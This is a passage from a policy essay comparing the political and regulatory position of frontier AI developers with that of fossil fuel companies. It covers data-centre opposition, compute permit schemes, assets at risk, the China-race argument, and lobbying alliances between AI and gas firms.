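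The point about sites fits the November results well, since hardly any of the votes stopped a project under construction. The word "distracts" is more doubtful, because most of the people fighting data centres would probably not otherwise be fighting something more important. They organised because somebody wanted to build next door. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats these land-use fights as a proxy for wider anxiety about AI's effect on jobs and daily life. If that is right, the campaigns have created local groups, lists of supporters and experienced organisers that a later campaign about AI itself could use. The work of building these is what usually stops a diffuse group from forming.

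But the groups might not make that move. In the TrueDot survey, 23 per cent of respondents named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centres, and 15 per cent named harms from AI. A company that built and paid for its own power plants could satisfy many opponents without changing its models. Electricity costs may also distract legislators, who have limited time. In September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance in Congress was about those costs.

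Banning data centers affects AI models only by limiting the supply of computing power. If enough states banned them, all developers, careful or reckless, would have to train more slowly or build abroad. A testing requirement would apply wherever the computers were, and would treat careful and reckless developers differently. The backers of Ohio's failed amendment hope to put it to voters in November 2027. It would again limit how much electricity a site may use, but not which models developers may train or release.

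## Are AI companies better placed than fossil fuel companies to shape their own rules?

AI companies are better placed than fossil fuel companies to shape the technical details of their rules, but probably worse placed to stop a rule altogether. Officials depend on AI developers for facts about the technology, which changes faster than laws do. But oil, gas and coal companies have more to lose from regulation, and so do many of their workers and customers.

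### Billions of emitters and a handful of developers

*Notes from the other existential risk*, a blog post by someone who has long worked on climate change, contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of frontier labs and suggests that AI might be easier to govern. Both numbers are about right, but the contrast is between people who burn fuel and companies that build models. OpenAI alone has around a billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

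Comparing producers with producers is fairer. InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* estimates each company's emissions by multiplying its output of coal, oil and gas by the carbon in the fuel, then adding emissions from its own operations. Nearly 90 per cent of the emissions it tracks come from customers burning what the companies sell. In 2024, 32 companies accounted for over half of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement, down from 38 companies five years earlier. The database's 166 active producers accounted for 80 per cent of the total.

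Most of the biggest producers don't need to lobby as ExxonMobil does, because governments own them. State-owned companies produced more than half of fossil fuel carbon emissions in 2024, while the five largest investor-owned companies, ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell, BP and ConocoPhillips, produced 5.5 per cent. Saudi Arabia's government is both Saudi Aramco's main owner and its regulator, so the company has hardly any separate regulator to capture. At the UN climate summit in November 2025, more than 80 countries backed a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, but producing countries blocked it. Countries that opposed the plan controlled 17 of the 20 largest emitters, according to Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies*.

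Frontier AI is still more concentrated. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53's duties for large developers cover five to eight companies. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) says the number of actors in AI is large and growing, but it includes universities, nations and open-source communities, most of which can't train a frontier model. A better reason for caution is that others could catch up. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A rule that covers only today's leaders may therefore not be enough for long.

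### Few firms are also easier to regulate

Olson's theory implies that half a dozen developers will organise more easily than thousands of American oil and gas producers. But a government can also inspect half a dozen developers more easily. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, points out that cloud companies already meter and bill for computing power, which makes it easier to measure than a model's abilities. He proposes a version of cap and trade in which a regulator limits the total computing power for high-stakes training and developers buy and sell permits to use it. In simplified form,

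permits needed = computing power × risk multiplier

Independent evaluators would help set the multiplier. Suppose two developers each want to use 100 units of computing power. The one with strong safeguards has a multiplier of 0.8 and needs 80 permits, while the one with weak safeguards has a multiplier of 1.5 and needs 150. If a permit costs $1 million, the second developer pays $70 million more, and it should pay for any improvement to its safeguards that costs less than the permits it would save.

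Christoph admits that computing power is only a stand-in for harm, and that developers might split up a training run to stay under the threshold. With so few buyers, a rich developer might also hoard permits to keep rivals from training, the kind of entry control Stigler expected industries to want. Christoph thinks reform will become politically harder as AI becomes more concentrated. He may be right, though the same concentration would make a law easier to enforce once it passed.

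A short list of companies also gives opponents someone to blame. New York and Vermont have passed laws that make large fossil fuel producers pay for climate damage. New York is seeking $75 billion, and its law includes a formula for converting a company's output into emissions. No one has a comparable formula for dividing the harm from AI among developers, although an accident might be easier to trace to its source because there are so few of them.

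### What a rule could destroy

Firms fight hardest when a rule threatens their existence. *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2020) describes climate politics as a contest between the owners of two kinds of assets. Climate-forcing assets, such as oil fields, lose value when governments cut emissions, while climate-vulnerable assets, such as coastal houses, lose value when governments don't. Politics becomes "existential" when an actor could completely lose something of central importance to it.

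Oil companies face such a threat because their reserves, refineries and drilling equipment earn money only from fossil fuels. Colgan and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping warming below 2°C could leave the industry with $4 trillion in worthless investments. They also argue that an issue can move between Wilson's categories over time. Fossil fuel companies at first received their subsidies almost unopposed, which is client politics. As climate policy threatened particular companies, and climate change threatened particular property owners, both sides organised and the contest moved towards interest-group politics. Each victory also helps the winners in the next fight, because owners whose assets keep their value can pay for more lobbying.

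No AI safety law so far threatens developers in this way. Publishing a safety plan leaves the business intact, and even a compulsory delay mostly postpones profits. If investors want a return of r a year, and a law delays all of a company's profits by t years, the company loses this share of its value:

1 − 1 / (1 + r)<sup>t</sup>

At a 10 per cent annual return, a six-month delay reduces an AI company's value by about 5 per cent. By comparison, an oil field that would have earned the same profit every year for 40 years loses about 37 per cent of its value if a law closes it after ten. But 5 per cent of a $1 trillion AI company is still about $50 billion, which is ample reason to lobby.

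A lasting ban on more capable models would threaten OpenAI and Anthropic much more than Google and Meta, which have other businesses to fall back on. Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic for products they have yet to build. The two companies rent most of their chips, so they own little hardware that a ban could make worthless, and the chips' owners could rent them to someone else. But OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and commitments like that are hard to reverse quickly. The threat to AI companies is inferred, since no government has imposed such a ban, while the threat to oil companies is well documented.

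AI companies may face more organised opponents later. Colgan and colleagues count labour as an asset, so a translator whose skills lose value because of AI is in a similar position to the owner of a house on an eroding coast. Record companies and songwriters have already organised over copyright. In climate politics, large investors eventually joined the opponents of fossil fuel companies. In 2017, institutions with $22 trillion in assets urged the G20 governments to keep supporting the Paris climate agreement.

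### Workers, customers and voters

Fossil fuel companies have many more natural allies among voters than AI companies do. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* attributes local support for drilling and mining to well-paid jobs, royalties for landowners and money for schools. Colgan and colleagues give the example of Belchatow, a Polish town of 60,000 people where the coal mine and power plants employ 8,000. Wyoming, North Dakota and West Virginia, the three US states with the highest emissions per person, have about 1 per cent of the country's population but elect six of its hundred senators.

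AI developers' jobs and taxes are concentrated in a few places, above all California, which has only two senators. Data centres are more widespread, but they need few permanent workers, and many towns don't want them. The evidence is thinner for AI than for fossil fuels because there is no good count of AI jobs and tax revenue by state.

Governments could change this by sharing the profits. Alaska saves part of its oil revenue in a permanent fund and pays residents a yearly dividend from it, so every household has a stake in the industry. Resources reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a similar national fund for AI. Such a fund could compensate people who lose their jobs, but it would also give voters a reason to oppose rules that reduce the companies' profits.

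Customers also depend more on fossil fuels than on AI, since fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy. A shortage affects heating and transport within days, and voters punish governments for high petrol prices. People are quickly coming to rely on AI, but most could still manage without it or switch to another developer. A rule about future models would let them keep using existing ones, whereas climate policy eventually has to replace the fuel people already burn.

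Public opinion is also a bigger problem for AI companies than for fossil fuel companies. Majorities in both parties want more AI regulation, even if few people base their vote on it, while the fossil fuel industry has one party's dependable support.

### Money, unity and speed

Technology companies are richer than fossil fuel companies. Margarida Silva of SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinationals, told TechCentral.ie that this is the main difference between AI firms and the oil and tobacco companies whose methods they copy. Nvidia is worth over $5 trillion, several times as much as ExxonMobil. But most major AI companies are not yet profitable, and neither industry spends anything close to what it could afford on lobbying, so the effect of this wealth gap on policy is doubtful.

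AI companies are less united than fossil fuel companies. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a plan to regulate frontier models, but they disagree about how much power the federal government should have. AI companies that fund opposing election campaigns are unlikely to present Congress with a single position. Coal and gas producers disagreed over carbon pricing, but both wanted to keep selling fossil fuels.

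Governments rely on both industries, but in different ways. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* notes that even fundamental AI research has moved from the public to the private sector, so officials need companies to explain the technology as well as supply it. Governments rely on fossil fuel companies more for revenue, and a state that pays for its schools with oil money can't easily replace that income.

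AI companies' biggest advantage is how fast their technology changes, which makes old rules obsolete and keeps regulators dependent on developers for current information. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. At that rate, it would have grown about ninefold in the 19 months between the introduction of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53. Oil drilling has also changed, for example with fracking, but over decades. Rapid change can, however, cause accidents before companies have prepared for them, so AI companies could lose this advantage after a disaster.

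| Feature | Fossil fuel companies | Frontier AI developers | Which industry it favours | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 32 behind over half of world emissions; thousands of US producers | Five to eight under California's law | AI, for organising, though also easier to regulate | Strong on numbers, weak on effects |
| Wealth | Large, established profits | Higher valuations, but many losses | AI, slightly | Strong on wealth, weak on effects |
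| Unity | Divided over carbon pricing, united on continued production | Divided over how strict rules should be | Fossil fuels | Strong |
| Jobs and tax revenue | Important to many regions | Concentrated in a few places | Fossil fuels | Strong for fossil fuels, thin for AI |
| Assets at risk | Reserves and equipment with no other use | Mostly expected future profits | Fossil fuels, which have more reason to fight | Strong for fossil fuels, inferred for AI |
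| Customers' dependence | Immediate and hard to replace | Growing, with alternatives | Fossil fuels, for now | Strong |
| Public attitudes | Split by party, with local support | Majorities in both parties want more rules | Fossil fuels | Strong, but few people vote on AI |
| Governments' reliance | Revenue, and often state ownership | Technical knowledge and access to models | AI on technical rules, fossil fuels where the state needs the revenue | Fairly strong |
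| Speed of technical change | Slow | Very fast | AI | Strong on speed, inferred on effects |

The features matter at different stages, so adding up the last two columns would give a misleading score. Jobs and threatened assets help an industry block a law, while speed and expertise help it weaken the details of a law that passes.

### Would strict rules hand the lead to China?

Chatham House notes that people who call for slower AI development are often told that China would win the race. That depends on how much a rule slows American developers and how far ahead they are. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. This comparison covers only cybersecurity and only models that outsiders can test.

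A month of testing before each release would cut a six-month lead in released models to five months, but the lead need not shrink further, because developers can train the next model while officials test the current one. A rule that slowed research by 10 per cent would set developers back about 1.2 months a year and eliminate the lead in five years if Chinese developers kept their pace. A disclosure law like SB 53 should cause almost no delay. It may help preserve the lead, because it requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased models from theft.

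The argument is therefore a weak objection to the laws American states have passed, but a serious one to a long pause that binds only American companies. China also regulates AI. Brookings describes its rules on registering algorithms and assessing some models' security, although they put much more emphasis on state control.

Similarly, in 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones such as China. *Notes from the other existential risk* says that climate campaigners long treated China as a wrecker, yet the country now makes over 80 per cent of the world's solar panels. The paper suggests that AI campaigners should not give up on China either. That is sensible, but China had a commercial reason to make solar panels and may have none to slow its AI companies.

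Oil and gas companies make a related argument about energy security, that a country producing less of its own fuel will depend on hostile suppliers. This is a serious concern in the short term, as Europe found when Russia cut its gas deliveries in 2022. For the longer term, Christiana Figueres, who led the UN climate body when countries adopted the Paris Agreement, argues instead that clean energy would bring greater security. Foreign governments can't cut off a country's sunlight, though they can restrict exports of solar panels.

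The China argument probably helps AI companies more than the energy security argument helps oil companies, because officials can count barrels of oil but need developers' help to judge who leads in AI. Still, the China argument often fails, and it did not save the moratorium on state AI laws. In June 2025 the Data Center Coalition, whose members include Google and Microsoft, asked senators to keep more of the clean-energy tax credits. *Tech giants want their say in megabill tax credit fight* (Brugger and Northey, 2025) reports that tech companies argued this would help beat China. Congress set early deadlines for the wind and solar credits anyway.

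### Gas for data centres

AI companies need electricity quickly, and gas companies want customers who will buy for decades. In June 2026 Chevron agreed to supply gas-fired power to a Microsoft data centre in West Texas (BNN Bloomberg's *Chevron signs power supply deal with Microsoft for Texas data centre* (2026)). The agreement lasts 20 years, and the planned project has a capacity of 2.67 gigawatts (World Oil's *Chevron signs 20-year Microsoft power deal for West Texas AI project* (2026)). Day and Chediak (2026), in *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*, count 99 proposed gas plants for data centres. Developers probably won't build them all, but together they would emit about 318 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly half of what InfluenceMap traces to ExxonMobil worldwide.

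The two industries also lobby together. ExxonMobil belongs to the AI Infrastructure Coalition with Google, Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz (Axios, *AI Infrastructure Coalition launches to push pro-AI policies*, 2025). Mike Sommers, head of the American Petroleum Institute, says AI's need for power "completely" changes the politics of permits (Axios, *Oil and gas lobby sees AI boost for 2025 permitting overhaul*, 2025). Google hired a lobbying firm to work on the permitting negotiations in Congress (Cama, *Who is lobbying Congress on permitting reform?*, 2026). Americans for Prosperity, the Kochs' campaign group, urged the Trump administration to deregulate the power sector for the sake of AI (DeSmog, *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show*, 2025).

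This alliance is real but narrow. AI companies mainly want electricity, whatever its source, which is why their trade group defended clean-energy credits that Americans for Prosperity wanted to cut. DeSmog reports that solar and wind make up nearly 80 per cent of planned American electricity projects. Oil companies also show no sign of caring whether AI developers must hire independent auditors.

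Gas companies probably gain more from the alliance than AI companies do. Technology companies were once prominent supporters of climate action. The Washington Post's *Power-hungry tech and energy companies share Trump’s zeal for fossil fuels* describes their response to Trump's abandonment of federal climate goals as muted. A technology company with a 20-year contract for gas power also has a new reason to oppose a carbon price if the contract passes the cost on to it. This moves its interests closer to those of an oil field's owner, in Colgan and colleagues' terms.

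The alliance gets AI companies electricity sooner but associates them with pollution and rising electricity bills. The oil industry rarely has to promise that its customers won't raise voters' bills. In March 2026, however, seven technology companies went to the White House to sign a pledge to "build, bring, or buy" the power their data centres need and pay for the grid upgrades, according to Argus Media's *Big Tech to sign pledge to pay for AI buildout* (2026).

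### Are AI companies using the oil industry's methods?

Silva says AI firms are using the oil and tobacco industries' tactics, and the Campaign Legal Center says they are following "Big Oil", "Big Pharma" and cryptocurrency companies. Both are right about many of the methods. Fossil fuel and AI companies alike hire former officials, fund friendly candidates and warn that regulation will eliminate jobs or help foreign rivals. Mobil bought space for its opinions in The New York Times, and OpenAI went further by buying TBPN, a technology talk show.

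But drug companies, banks and trade unions use most of these methods too, so the resemblance is weak evidence that AI companies are deceiving the public or capturing their regulators. The most damning parallel would be with Exxon's denial of a danger it knew about, but on catastrophic risks the leading AI developers have done nearly the opposite. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, whereas oil executives in the 1990s did not publicly warn that their product might end civilisation.

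A developer could still be candid about distant catastrophes while being evasive about failures in its current products. The closest parallel to Exxon would be a company that publicly cast doubt on a serious danger its own tests had shown. Outsiders would need internal documents to know whether a developer had done this, and they have no archive like the one from Exxon.
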